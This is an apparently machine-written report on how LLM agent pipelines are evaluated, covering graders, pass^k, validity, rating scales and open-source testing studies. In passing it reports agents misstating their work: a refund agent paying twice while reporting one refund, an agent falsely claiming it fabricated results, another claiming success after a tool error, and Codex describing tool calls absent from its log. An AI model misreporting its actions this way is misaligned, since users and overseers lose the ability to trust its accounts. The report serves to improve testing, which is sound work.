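# Levels of rigour in evaluating LLM agent pipelines: scoring depth, trajectory inspection and independent verification

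## Agent pipelines, and three ways in which a test can be shallow or thorough

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text. On its own, it can draft a refund letter but can't issue the refund. An LLM agent pipeline combines an LLM with the code, tools, prompts and memory it needs to carry out multi-step tasks, such as finding a customer's record, updating it and telling the customer about the change. Companies use these pipelines in customer service, software development and office work. A pipeline with access to a payment system can lose money as well as give wrong answers, so its builders test it first. Some tests check a single function and finish in milliseconds, but a pipeline can pass all of these and still do its job wrongly. More thorough testing includes examining the finished work closely, checking the steps the agent took, and having people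 outside the team confirm the result.

### A refund agent, step by step

Suppose a shop's support agent handles refunds. The agent must verify the customer's identity, look up the order, refund at most $100 and send a confirmation. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses nearly the same example.

The harness is the software around the model that runs its tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and a refund agent can run on the same loop. The harness assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the customer's message, and sends it to the model. The model's reply is either a message for the customer or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a function. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the function, adds the result to the prompt and sends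 the prompt to the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a message and no tool call.

Suppose a customer writes that a $60 blender arrived broken. The model first asks for an email address and a postcode. Once the customer answers, the model calls the identity tool, which returns a match, and then the order tool, which returns an order for one $60 blender, delivered and not yet refunded. It calls the refund tool with the amount 60 and gets back a transaction number. It then calls the confirmation tool, and only after that tells the customer that the money is on its way.

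That closing message ends the loop, but Bolin points out that it is not the agent's only output, because tool calls also change things outside the conversation. A coding agent's main product is usually the code it edits. The refund agent's main product is a row in the shop's payment records, but the loop ends the same way whether or not that row exists.

### The vocabulary of a test

A *task* is one test case with defined inputs and success criteria. Here it would consist of the broken blender, a shop database in a known starting condition, and the requirement that exactly one refund of $60 exist at the end. A *trial* is one attempt at the task. The *trajectory* is the full record of a trial, including messages, tool calls, tool results and any visible reasoning. Engineers also call it a transcript, trace or log. The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the trial ends, not what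 the agent says it did. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

A *grader* is whatever decides whether a trial succeeded. It can be code, a person or another language model (a *model judge*), and one task can have several graders. An *evaluation suite* is a collection of tasks that test related abilities, for instance refunds, cancellations and escalations. The *evaluation harness* is the software that sets up the tasks, runs the trials and collects the grades. It is separate from the harness around the model. A score always reflects the model and its own harness together, so the same model can score differently inside another company's software.

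In customer-service test suites, a second language model often plays the customer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of this kind. The simulated customer has private instructions and sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls. When it emits a stop marker, the conversation ends and grading begins.

### One run under three graders

In a faulty version of the blender trial, the agent verifies the customer, finds the order, refunds $60 and tells the customer so. The customer asks what time the refund went through. The refund tool returned no time, but instead of admitting this, the agent calls the tool again. The second call refunds another $60 from the shop's account, and the agent writes, "Your $60 refund has gone through."

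A *unit test* is an automatic check of one component, often with the model replaced by fixed replies. LangChain's *Unit testing*, a documentation page for a software library for building agents, describes a fake model that returns scripted text, tool calls and errors, which makes the tests fast, free and repeatable. For the refund agent, a programmer would script a $60 call and check that the refund function accepts it, then script a $140 call and check that the function refuses it. Both tests pass because the function applies the $100 limit to each call, but neither test covers a second call, because nobody scripted one.

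An answer check compares the final message with a reference, in this case that the customer has received $60. That passes too. An end-state check opens the payment records, expects one refund of $60 and finds two. It fails the trial. (The two refunds together also exceed the $100 limit, although neither does alone.)

Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) recorded a real run of this kind in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, a Salesforce suite of 555 customer-management tasks. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to take a $15.50 payment, send a receipt, award loyalty points and log the transaction, and it did all four correctly. The simulated customer then pressed for timestamps and identifiers that the tools had not returned. The agent falsely replied that it had made up its earlier result, and on a later turn it ran the whole checkout again, leaving the customer with 310 loyalty points instead of 155. The run passed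 the checks on the agent's actions, their arguments, their order and its replies, and failed only the end-state check.

When the shop's agent gives a satisfactory reply but has made a mistake, the mistake is more likely to be a skipped step than a duplicate. Across the sixteen systems that Banerjee and colleagues tested, 5,592 trials passed the check on the agent's replies, but 650 of those, about one in nine, failed some other check. In 508 of them, the agent left out a required operation or performed it too few times. Only 44 failed the check on the expected end state, partly because only 180 of the 555 tasks include such a check.

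*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft and four universities, includes a trial that shows how this happens. An employee asked for wider access to an internal application. The tool returned an error because the agent had not first revoked the employee's existing read-only access. The agent still told the employee that it had updated the access. The end-state check found 12 access records instead of the expected 13, and five support tickets instead of six.

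### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A model's output varies between runs, so a single trial is weak evidence. Two measures summarise repeated trials, and they answer to different needs. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds. *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If each trial of a task succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

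If an agent has a 75% chance of success on each of three independent trials, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@k) is about 98%, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^k) is about 42%. Code generation researchers already used pass@k, which suits work where a programmer can run several candidate solutions and keep one that works. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where a shop cannot attempt a refund three times and keep the best result.

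In practice, p is unknown. If a team runs n trials of a task and c succeed, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The suite's score is the average of this estimate over its tasks. *AgentWorld* (2026) tests agents against simulated users of different temperaments. In one of its refund-checking tasks, a model judge passed the agent on a single run. A separate rerun of 16 trials, graded on the end state, put pass^1 at 0.88, pass^4 at 0.55 and pass^8 at 0.23. The formula gives these values for 14 successes, so two failures were enough to bring the estimated chance of eight straight successes below one in four.

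Raising a suite's average success rate to the power k underestimates pass^k when tasks differ in difficulty. In the study by Li and colleagues, which ran 507 business tasks 20 times each, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of trials. If every task had been equally hard, the chance of 20 successes in a row would have been about 0.03%. Its measured pass^20 was 47.53%, so its failures were concentrated in particular tasks. The smaller model Qwen3.8-27B was far more erratic, solving 89.35% of the tasks at least once in 20 tries but with a pass^20 of only 10.93%. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. GPT-5.4 succeeded in more trials than GPT-6 Astra (65.36% against 58.31%), but Astra passed 231 tasks in all 20 trials and GPT-5.4 passed only 128.

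### What the end state leaves out

A refund agent that skips the identity check but happens to pay the right customer leaves the payment records exactly as a correct run would, so checking the final state of those records cannot distinguish the two runs, however many times the team repeats the test. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) commends the suite by Yao and colleagues because comparing databases gives an unambiguous criterion of success. But Yao and colleagues acknowledge that meeting this criterion may be "necessary but not sufficient", since an agent might issue a return without the explicit confirmation that the shop's policy requires.

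To catch such a run, a tester has to look at the trajectory, but evaluators disagree about how strictly to grade it. Anthropic warns against tests that demand a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. Li and colleagues went further and removed tasks whose checks depended on the path. Banerjee and colleagues, by contrast, enforced an explicit order of actions in 164 of their 555 tasks.

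The conflict is smaller than it looks, because a test can enforce only the sequences that matter. It can require the agent to verify identity before paying, which is one of the shop's own rules, and still let it look up the order before or after reading the refund policy. A test that fixes the sequence of those last two steps will fail good runs. Anthropic's own refund example lists identity verification, a refund of at most $100 and a confirmation among its required tool calls.

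Code can check a rule like that on every trajectory. Vaguer requirements, such as not misleading the customer, need a person or a model judge. Judges also make mistakes. In the double checkout, the model judge was given only the visible messages and reported no contradiction, although one message denied a payment that another had correctly reported. A team therefore has to compare its automatic checks with what people find when they read the same logs. The sample has to include passed trials, because people tend to read failed ones anyway but have no prompt to look at a trial that was wrongly passed.

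### Who does the testing

The builders of a refund agent usually write its tests too, based on the same understanding of the job. If they never considered that two refunds can add up to more than the limit, the agent will lack a safeguard against it and the test suite will lack a task for it. They also adjust prompts until the tests pass, which makes the tests easier for the agent than customers' requests will be. Held-out tasks, which the builders do not see during development, reduce the second problem. *Independent verification* addresses both problems by having a grader or party that did not build the pipeline, and gains nothing from a good score, confirm the result. An outside party needs to examine the tasks, the grader and the logs as well as re-run the tests, because a grader that ignores duplicate refunds will give the same wrong score whoever runs it.

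### The three dimensions together

These considerations give three dimensions along which a test can be shallow or thorough. *Scoring depth* is how much of the definition of success the grader checks. *Trajectory inspection* means examining the path the agent took as well as the outcome. The third dimension is *independent verification*. The table divides each dimension into four levels, with the least demanding at the top. This arrangement is the report's own, not an official standard, and published schemes divide evaluation differently. For example, *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that search for information, distinguishes component, trajectory and system outcome.

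| Step | Scoring depth | Trajectory inspection | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks on components, with fixed replies in place of the model | None | The builders test and report |
| 2 | Final answer against a reference | The team keeps logs and reads them after failures | A separate grader and held-out tasks |
| 3 | End state, including what should not have changed, over repeated trials | Rules or a model judge check every run | An outside party re-runs the pipeline |
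| 4 | Judgement by experts or in real use | People validate those checks against their own reading, for passes as well as failures | The outside party also audits tasks, grader and logs |

A higher step does not make a lower one redundant. A unit test, for example, is still the quickest way to learn that someone has broken the refund function. LangChain recommends unit tests alongside trajectory evaluations and integration tests, which make real network calls.

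A test can also rank high in one column and low in another. The suite by Li and colleagues reaches the third step of scoring depth, with 20 trials per task and checks that reject missing, wrong and extra changes to the records. Its pass mark does not depend on the path, though, and the researchers used the trajectories mainly to classify failed trials. Banerjee and colleagues check both the path and the result of every run but rank low on independence, because the same team wrote the tasks and the graders, built the reference agent and reported the scores. They had an auditor judge 16 selected runs without seeing the automatic verdicts, but they do not claim that an independent panel of experts reviewed all 555 tasks. Conversely, an outside laboratory could put a list of refund-policy questions to the shop's agent and mark the answers impartially, but learn nothing about whether the agent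 pays customers twice.

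## Theory: definitions of a valid evaluation and published scales of rigour

More rigour on any of these three dimensions takes time and money, so a team needs to know what the extra checking should achieve. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines an evaluation as rigorous if and only if it has both task validity and outcome validity. *Task validity* means that an agent succeeds at a task exactly when it has the ability under test. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports success exactly when the agent succeeded.

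### Two equivalences and four faults

Each equivalence can fail in either direction, so there are four kinds of fault. Suppose a customer asks the refund agent for money back long after the return period has ended. The agent should look up the order, read the policy and refuse, which leaves the payment records unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves them unchanged, so an end-state check passes both. Zhu and colleagues call this a shortcut, because the agent succeeds without having the ability being tested. On the airline tasks by Yao and colleagues, an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38%, a higher share than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

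An impossible task has the reverse effect and makes a capable agent fail, as when the shop's order tool stops responding halfway through a trial. The remaining faults are in the grader. A check that stops at the first $60 refund it finds will pass an agent that paid the refund twice. A check that searches the confirmation for the exact text "$60.00" will fail an agent that wrote "60 dollars".

Shortcuts and lenient graders raise the score, while impossible tasks and overly strict graders lower it. How far the score moves depends on the agent. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent really has the ability to do, α the chance that it passes a task it can't do, and β the chance that it fails a task it can do. Then

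expected score = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α.

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, an agent that can do 30% of the tasks scores 41%, and one that can do 90% scores 83%, so a real difference of 60 points shrinks to 42. An agent that can do two thirds of the tasks gets exactly the right score, although the test grades about 13% of its attempts incorrectly. Running more trials doesn't correct these distortions, because it reduces only the random error. α and β can also differ between agents, since tuning prompts against the suite can raise α without anyone noticing.

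Zhu and colleagues turned the definition into a checklist with parts on task validity, outcome validity and reporting. When they applied it to ten well-known benchmarks, they found faults in both task validity and outcome validity. Several items apply directly to the refund suite. The team should write an automatic solver that completes each task, to prove that the task is possible. It should clear each trial's data before the next trial begins and keep the reference answers where the agent can't reach them. An end-state check should accept every state that a correct run could produce, and it should cover records that the agent had no reason to touch. Odd patterns of results can also point to faults. If agents keep failing an easy task, the task may be impossible, and if they succeed only on the hard tasks, there may be a shortcut.

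A suite could satisfy all of this and still mislead the shop. Its refund tasks might be flawless, but it might have no tasks for exchanges, which the agent handles badly. The simulated customer might also be easier to deal with than a real one.

### Losses at three stages

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, brings these two problems into a single model with the grader. Each stage of an evaluation gets a validity between 0 and 1, and the validity of the whole can't exceed their product:

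V_total ≤ V1 × V2 × V3.

V1 measures how closely the tasks in the suite match the work that the suite should represent. It is one minus the total variation distance between the two, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. If 30% of the shop's requests concern exchanges and the suite has none, but covers everything else in proportion, V1 is 0.70. V2 measures how closely the agent's success with simulated users agrees with its success with real people. V3 is a coefficient of agreement between the grader and an independent reference, usually corrected for the agreement expected by chance.

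In Caban's example, the tasks lose 30% of the valid signal, the simulation 20% and the judgement 25%. The resulting bound is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42, even though no stage loses more than 30%. Caban proposes independently validating a score before basing a consequential decision on it if the bound is 0.50 or lower, and redesigning the evaluation if the bound is 0.30 or lower. To exceed 0.50, three equally good stages would each have to retain about 80% of the valid signal.

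### Simulated customers and real ones

The best measurements for any of the three stages concern the simulated users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer in the retail tasks by Yao and colleagues. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of trials when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and in 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A team could therefore raise its agent's success rate by nearly nine percentage points by changing only the simulated customer.

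They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had chosen three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks that the agent never solved in five simulated runs to tasks that it solved every time. On this selection the simulated success rate is 50% by construction, and with American participants the agent reached 45.2%. That looks close, but the average hides errors in both directions. On the tasks that the agent had never solved with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On those it had solved in three runs out of five, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time. Averaged over the levels without regard to sign, the gap was 15.1 points. (Some of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from the selection, since a task that fails five times in a row has often been unlucky as well as hard.)

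The error also depends on who the customer is. With speakers of Standard American English, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of trials, and the average gap from the simulation was 11.7 points. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, it succeeded in 39.4%, and the average gap was 20.3 points. Among participants aged 55 and over, the success rates for the two groups were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in this age range. Differences between the countries were not statistically significant.

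Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison with a newer agent, GPT-5.2. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 retail and airline tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of trials with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of trials. The conversations suggest that this is because simulated customers tend to supply every detail at the start and stay courteous when the agent blunders. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages were short and 49.0% were polite, compared with 29.0% and 15.3% of people's messages.

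The result with people may not be accurate either. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people, compared with 40.0% in simulation. Unlike real customers, their participants worked from written instructions, and a trial fails if the participant forgets one of the requests. Agents may therefore appear to do better in simulation partly because simulated customers follow their instructions more carefully than the participants did.

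It is also unclear whether simulation distorts comparisons between agents, which many teams use benchmarks to make. If simulation raised every agent's score by ten points, their ranking would stay the same. Both studies had people use only one agent, so neither could test this. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to check the ranking. Prompting the simulator to behave more like a person is not a dependable substitute for testing with people. When Zhou and colleagues tried it on 50 tasks, some of the simulator's habits moved closer to those of people, but overall resemblance fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with a prompt that limited politeness, which narrowed the gap for the groups the simulator had represented worst.

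### Where the multiplication breaks down

These studies support Caban's claim that simulation is a separate source of error, but the formula has much less support. Caban calls it a heuristic and justifies it by analogy with signal and noise rather than with a proof. One of its three factors is a distance between distributions and the other two are measures of agreement, so their product is not guaranteed to be meaningful as a percentage.

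The formula also assumes that the stages fail independently. Suppose, more simply than in Caban's definitions, that each V is the share of tasks a stage handles correctly. If the faults in the example are independent, 42% of tasks come through all three stages intact. If the faults affect the same tasks, up to 70% do, and if they overlap as little as possible, only 25% do. Caban argues that the true validity may lie below the product when the stages share a bias, for instance when one company's models write the tasks, play the customer and grade the result. Under the simpler definition it could also lie above the product, so 0.42 is no longer an upper limit.

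V3 causes the most trouble in practice. It measures agreement between raters, but many agent benchmarks have only one rater, a fixed rule that compares databases or runs unit tests. Such a rule always agrees with itself, even when it is wrong. Caban gives the example of a grader that looks for the word "Paris" in answers to a question about the capital of France, and so passes "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time. V3 is therefore undefined for the suite by Yao and colleagues, OSWorld (tasks on a desktop computer) and SWE-bench (repairs to software). WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, uses a model judge for some answers, but Caban found no published comparison of that judge with people. As a result, Caban has no total for any of the four benchmarks.

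The other factors are rough too. Caban sets V1 at 0.62 for the retail tasks by Yao and colleagues because the do-nothing agent passed 38%, but that result is from the airline tasks. The accompanying V2 of 0.88, for speakers of Standard American English, does come from the retail tasks. For OSWorld and SWE-bench, Caban bases V1 on faults that Zhu and colleagues had classed as problems of outcome validity, which would belong in V3.

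A fixed rule can still be compared with people's judgments, as Zhou and colleagues did. Their participants considered 70.6% of the trials that failed the automatic check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. That agreement is poor, but the check was not necessarily wrong each time, since a customer who receives a refund against the shop's policy may well call the conversation a success. For the shop, a better reference would be someone who knows the policy and can see the records. The formula is still useful as a list of three things to measure, but a team that has measured only two of them has no basis for reporting a total.

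### Scales that grade the evidence

Other fields record how good a product is separately from how closely anyone has checked it, rather than combining them in a single number. The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, do this with seven Evaluation Assurance Levels. CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 15408-5:2023* (2023), the European edition, labels the lowest, EAL1, "functionally tested" and the highest, EAL7, "formally verified design and tested". The level describes the rigour of the evaluation and is independent of the security functions the maker claims, so a product with few protections can hold a high level. Licensed laboratories carry out the evaluations, and the scale therefore covers independent verification as well as scoring depth. It was built for security products in general and has no counterpart to reading an agent's trajectory.

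The ML Test Score, which Breck and colleagues published in 2017, lists 28 tests of whether a machine-learning system is ready for production. A test that the team runs by hand earns half a point, and an automated one earns a full point. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals. This scoring system rewards a form of scoring depth but not independence, since the evidence comes from an interview with the team. Giving manual tests only half credit also suits agents less well than earlier systems, since people have to check the automatic graders by hand.

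*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) cites both schemes as precedents for its own scale, which rates one released version of an agent from 0 to 7 stripes. Assessors rate 40 capabilities from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong), such as whether a run can continue without limit or whether consequential actions wait for approval. They separately record where the evidence for each rating came from. The table shows the credit given to each kind of evidence and the highest level a release can reach when its safety behaviours are supported by that kind of evidence.

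| Evidence | Source | Credit | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Documentation | 0.50 | 2 stripes |
| E2 | Code or configuration | 0.70 | 2 stripes |
| E3 | The developer's own runs, checked for integrity | 0.85 | 4 stripes |
| E4 | A published suite that anyone can re-run | 0.95 | 6 stripes |
| E5a | Runs in the assessor's own test environment | 1.00 | 6 stripes |
| E5b | Testing independent of developer and assessor | 1.00 | 7 stripes |

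Each capability's score is its rating divided by three, multiplied by its credit. The average of these scores, weighted by severity, gives a total out of 100, with one stripe for every 12.5 points. Naik and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying rating by credit gives a strong safeguard that exists only in the documentation a higher score (0.50) than an adequate one that the assessor has seen in the code (0.47).

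Separate rules, called gates, reduce this problem by capping the number of stripes. A release with a weak safety capability stays at one stripe whatever its score. To get more than two stripes, a release must have demonstrated up to five safety behaviours in runs, depending on what the agent does: stopping, reporting failures, keeping outside text apart from instructions, controlling consequential actions and isolating any code that it executes. For the refund agent, testing failure reporting would require at least ten scenarios with tool errors, timeouts or malformed replies, each repeated at least five times. The agent would have to tell the customer or the calling software what it did and didn't do in every repetition. An agent with a 90% chance of reporting accurately in each independent trial would pass all fifty about once in 200 attempts.

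AgentStripes ranks high on trajectory inspection and independent verification, at least in its upper levels. It ranks low on scoring depth because it doesn't measure whether the agent does its job. For example, a refund agent with every safeguard could still misread half the orders.

So far Naik and colleagues have tested only the lower levels of the scale. They assessed 30 public Python repositories from code and documentation without running any agent, so no repository could receive more than two stripes. Three model judges read up to 90,000 characters from each repository. Seventeen repositories received one stripe and one received two. The judges couldn't determine a level for the other 12 because they hadn't seen files they needed, although the repositories contained those files.

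When a new panel of judges read the same material, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. A separate comparison of 22 repositories used a different panel and, for most repositories, a different selection of files. Only 11 levels stayed the same, no better than chance. The individual ratings still agreed well, but the levels differed because one panel could rate capabilities that the other could not. A single missing file can leave a safety requirement unchecked and so lower the reported level. A difference in level between two agents could therefore reflect which files were selected. Naik and colleagues set the thresholds by their own judgement, and accepting a rating of 1 instead of 2 for the safety capabilities would change 13 of the 30 levels. They also revised the rules after seeing results from the same repositories.

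The Agentic Product Maturity Ladder rates products by their benchmark results, which AgentStripes leaves out. MLCommons (2025), an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks, describes the ladder as a collection of benchmarks for agentic products. According to Naik and colleagues, it gives a product a level from R0 to R5 for each task the product supports, based on these results and not on the safeguards in the code. They associate R1 with task performance and R5 with consistency. A shop could in principle learn that an agent is reliable at refunds but unreliable at exchanges, which a single number of stripes would not show. The ladder mainly covers scoring depth. A consortium's benchmarks are also more independent than a developer's own tests, although employees of Google and Microsoft, which sell agents, helped write the ladder.

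MLCommons justifies the ladder by arguing that current agent benchmarks are not designed to inform deployment decisions, and that trust would require tests across thousands of tasks. The published version is a prototype, and there is no evidence yet that a higher rung means fewer failures in use. Naik and colleagues write that their evaluation of AgentStripes doesn't relate its levels to any outcome either, and they have proposed a study of whether agents with higher scores fail less often when testers inject faults. In their review of the field, the closest thing to a validation is for CLEAR, a composite of cost, speed, efficacy, assurance and reliability that doesn't assign levels. Its scores correlated at 0.83 with how ready 15 managers of company deployments judged the agents to be, against 0.41 for accuracy alone, but the managers could have misjudged readiness.

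## Code studies and surveys: how developers test their agents

Rating schemes such as AgentStripes set out what developers should test. Open-source projects are the easiest place to see what developers do test, because they usually keep their tests beside the program. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined 157 agent projects with at least 100 stars on GitHub. They found conventional software tests in 137 projects (87.3%) and tests of security or safety in 95 (60.5%). About half, 78 projects, had an evaluation, a benchmark or a simulated attack. Only eight had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks, in which a web page or file contains text meant to give the agent new instructions.

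Safeguards are far more common than tests that try to get past them. In 156 of the projects, the agent can send data or trigger actions over a network, and 143 of those include some kind of approval or authorisation step. But the counts record only that a test or safeguard exists. A project with one evaluation script counts the same as one with hundreds of tasks, and an agent that needs approval to run a command by one route may be able to run it by another without it.

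### What the tests look at

For *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 15,964 test functions from 39 frameworks (reusable libraries for building agents) and 110,891 from 439 applications built on such frameworks. They drew random samples of 377 and 382 functions, respectively, and sorted them by hand into ten patterns. One test can follow several patterns, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

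| Pattern | What the test does | Frameworks | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion-based | Checks a result directly, for instance against an expected value | 81.5% | 72.9% |
| Parameterised | Runs the same test on many inputs | 28.7% | 26.1% |
| Negative | Checks that bad input produces the right error | 27.4% | 22.9% |
| Test double | Puts a stand-in where the model, a tool or a database would be | 23.9% | 20.5% |
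| Membership | Looks for an item or phrase somewhere in the output | 15.9% | 21.6% |
| Mock assertion | Checks that the program called the stand-in as expected | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| Snapshot | Compares the output with a saved copy | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Value range | Checks that a value falls within set bounds | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| Hyperparameter control | Turns the model's randomness down to make its output repeatable | 0.5% | 0.8% |
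| DeepEval | Has a model judge score the output, using a library of that name | 0.0% | 1.1% |

Only the last two patterns are new with agents. The other eight come from ordinary software or machine-learning projects, and developers often choose the ones that tolerate variation in the output. For example, a test that searches a reply for a company's name still passes when the model words the rest differently.

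Hasan and colleagues also recorded which part of the agent each test examines. Tools and similar resources, such as databases and document parsers, account for 29.7% of the framework tests and about 39% of the application tests. The model accounts for about 5% of each, compared with 24–30% in earlier machine-learning projects. Prompts account for around 1%, or roughly four tests per sample. (The paper's abstract puts tools and workflows alone at over 70% of the effort. In the detailed results, it takes four kinds of component to reach 65% in frameworks and 75.6% in applications. The other two are outputs and logs, and operating conditions such as timeouts.)

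Prompts need testing because one that works today can stop working when the provider updates the model. Hasan and colleagues imagine a home assistant that turns on the lights when a user says "It's too dark to read". After an unannounced update, it sometimes asks whether the user would like a lamp on instead. Nobody has changed the assistant's code, so the tests of the lighting tool still pass. They propose that developers keep a fixed set of requests, with the expected behaviour for each, and re-run it whenever the model changes.

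Such tests need something that can grade free text, and model judges cost money. Hasan and colleagues cite a 2025 figure of nearly $79 per 1,000 evaluations with a top reasoning model. At that price, grading 50 tasks with five trials each costs about $20, which is affordable before a release but adds up if the suite runs after every code change. Developers also prefer to test things they can control and observe, and their usual tools encourage this. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), the standard Python test frameworks have no built-in way to check a trajectory or an output that varies between runs.

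The figure of 1% probably understates how much developers test their prompts. The study assigns each test to a single component, so a test that runs the whole agent, including its prompt, may be counted under another component. The study also covers only Python files whose names begin with "test_", so it would miss a separate set of evaluation tasks with its own script, such as the one Dai and colleagues found in Alibaba's DeepResearch agent. The results for applications also depend heavily on a few projects. The ten largest contain about 70% of the test functions, and they should make up a similar share of the sample because Hasan and colleagues sampled each project in proportion to its size.

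### Testing with fixed replies

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how to test an agent's parts and the connections between them without relying on the model's varying output. The method comes from BMW and Amazon Web Services, and BMW's example is a prototype assistant for drivers.

The agent records a trace of each turn in OpenTelemetry, a widely used format for logging what a program does, with a separate entry for every model call, memory access and tool call. The tester can replace the model with a mock, a stand-in that gives scripted replies, such as LangChain's fake model. An assertion then compares the trace with what the tester expected, and the test fails if they differ. For the refund agent, a tester could script the mock to call the refund tool with the amount 60, then assert that the trace shows a single refund of $60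 and that the harness passed the transaction number back to the model.

A mock can also replace the model for part of a conversation. In one of the BMW tests, a driver lets the agent diagnose the car and then asks for winter tyres. The tester scripts the greeting, the diagnosis and the message that everything is fine. The real model then takes over, and the test asserts that the agent lists the available appointments and books the right one. The test also asserts that the agent ran the diagnosis, but the script made that call, so if this assertion fails, the fault is in the tool or the harness. A missing booking, however, could be the model's mistake.

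These tests are quick and repeatable enough to run after every code change. They also help locate faults. If the whole agent fails to issue a refund, separate tests of the order lookup, the refund tool and the handling of tool calls can narrow down the cause. Kohl and colleagues report these benefits from their developers' experience and acknowledge that they haven't made a comparison with a team working without such tests.

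A fixed reply can't show that the model will choose the right action, because the tester has already chosen it. If someone deletes the line in the refund agent's prompt that tells it to verify the customer's identity, a test that scripts every reply will still pass, since the mock returns the same replies whatever the prompt contains. To notice the change, the team has to run the real model, preferably several times, though it can still use stand-ins for the tools. Kohl and colleagues do this with an agent that diagnoses faults in cloud services. Their test supplies tool results that point to a known cause, such as a changed firewall rule, and checks whether the agent finds it.

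A script also tests only the model replies that someone thought to put in it. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 255 bugs from 3,037 well-discussed reports about two coding agents (OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI) and two frameworks (LangChain and CrewAI). These bugs appear only when the model gives a particular kind of reply and the harness handles it badly. The session crashed in 71 cases, and in 108 the agent carried on and produced a wrong result without any error or warning.

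One user asked Codex to check a web application. Codex reported that it had started the application, opened the browser's developer tools and watched the network traffic, but its log contained no such tool calls. In another case, the harness's summary of a long conversation left out the files Codex had already edited, and Codex began planning the work again. A programmer can script a test for a case like this once users have reported it, but few would think of it beforehand. Users can only report silent errors they notice, so the true number is probably even higher than reported.

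### How much of the harness the tests run

The code that handles the model's replies therefore deserves thorough testing. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how thoroughly this code is tested in ten large open-source agents. They define it as every statement in the harness that depends on the model's output, either because it uses data from a reply or because the reply determines whether it runs. In the refund agent, this includes the line that compares the requested amount with $100, because the amount comes from a tool call, but not the line that loads the shop's database password. On average, such code makes up 22% of an agent's lines but 32% of its branches, the alternative paths a program can take at each condition.

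*Line coverage* is the share of lines that the tests run, and *branch coverage* is the share of branches they run. If the refund code deducts a fee for opened items, a test with an opened item may run every line, but it covers only one of the two branches because no test uses an unopened item.

Neither measure shows whether the tests would detect a mistake. Xiong and colleagues measure this with the *mutation score*. A program plants small faults in the code, one at a time, and re-runs the tests. The score is the share of faults that make a previously passing test fail. For example, the refund agent's two unit tests cover both branches by checking that a $60 refund succeeds and a $140 refund does not. If the planted fault changes "refuse anything over $100" to "refuse $100 or more", both tests still pass, although the agent can no longer refund exactly $100.

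On average across the ten agents, the developers' tests ran 44.27% of the lines and 41.18% of the branches in the code that depends on model output, and caught 33.60% of the planted faults. About 38% of the faults were in code that no test ran, and another 26% were in code that the tests ran without detecting them. The rest of the software is not clearly better tested, since coverage across whole projects averaged 49.48% of lines and 36.84% of branches.

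Xiong and colleagues also examined a sample of 700 decisions in the code that depends on model output. The existing tests tried every outcome for 26% of them and no outcome for 50%. Decisions about tool calls were the most often fully tested, at 38%, probably because tool calls have an explicit format that a tester can copy and vary. Only 18% of decisions about recovering from errors and 14% of those about coordinating the agent's work were fully tested. Testing either kind often requires recreating several earlier steps of a run.

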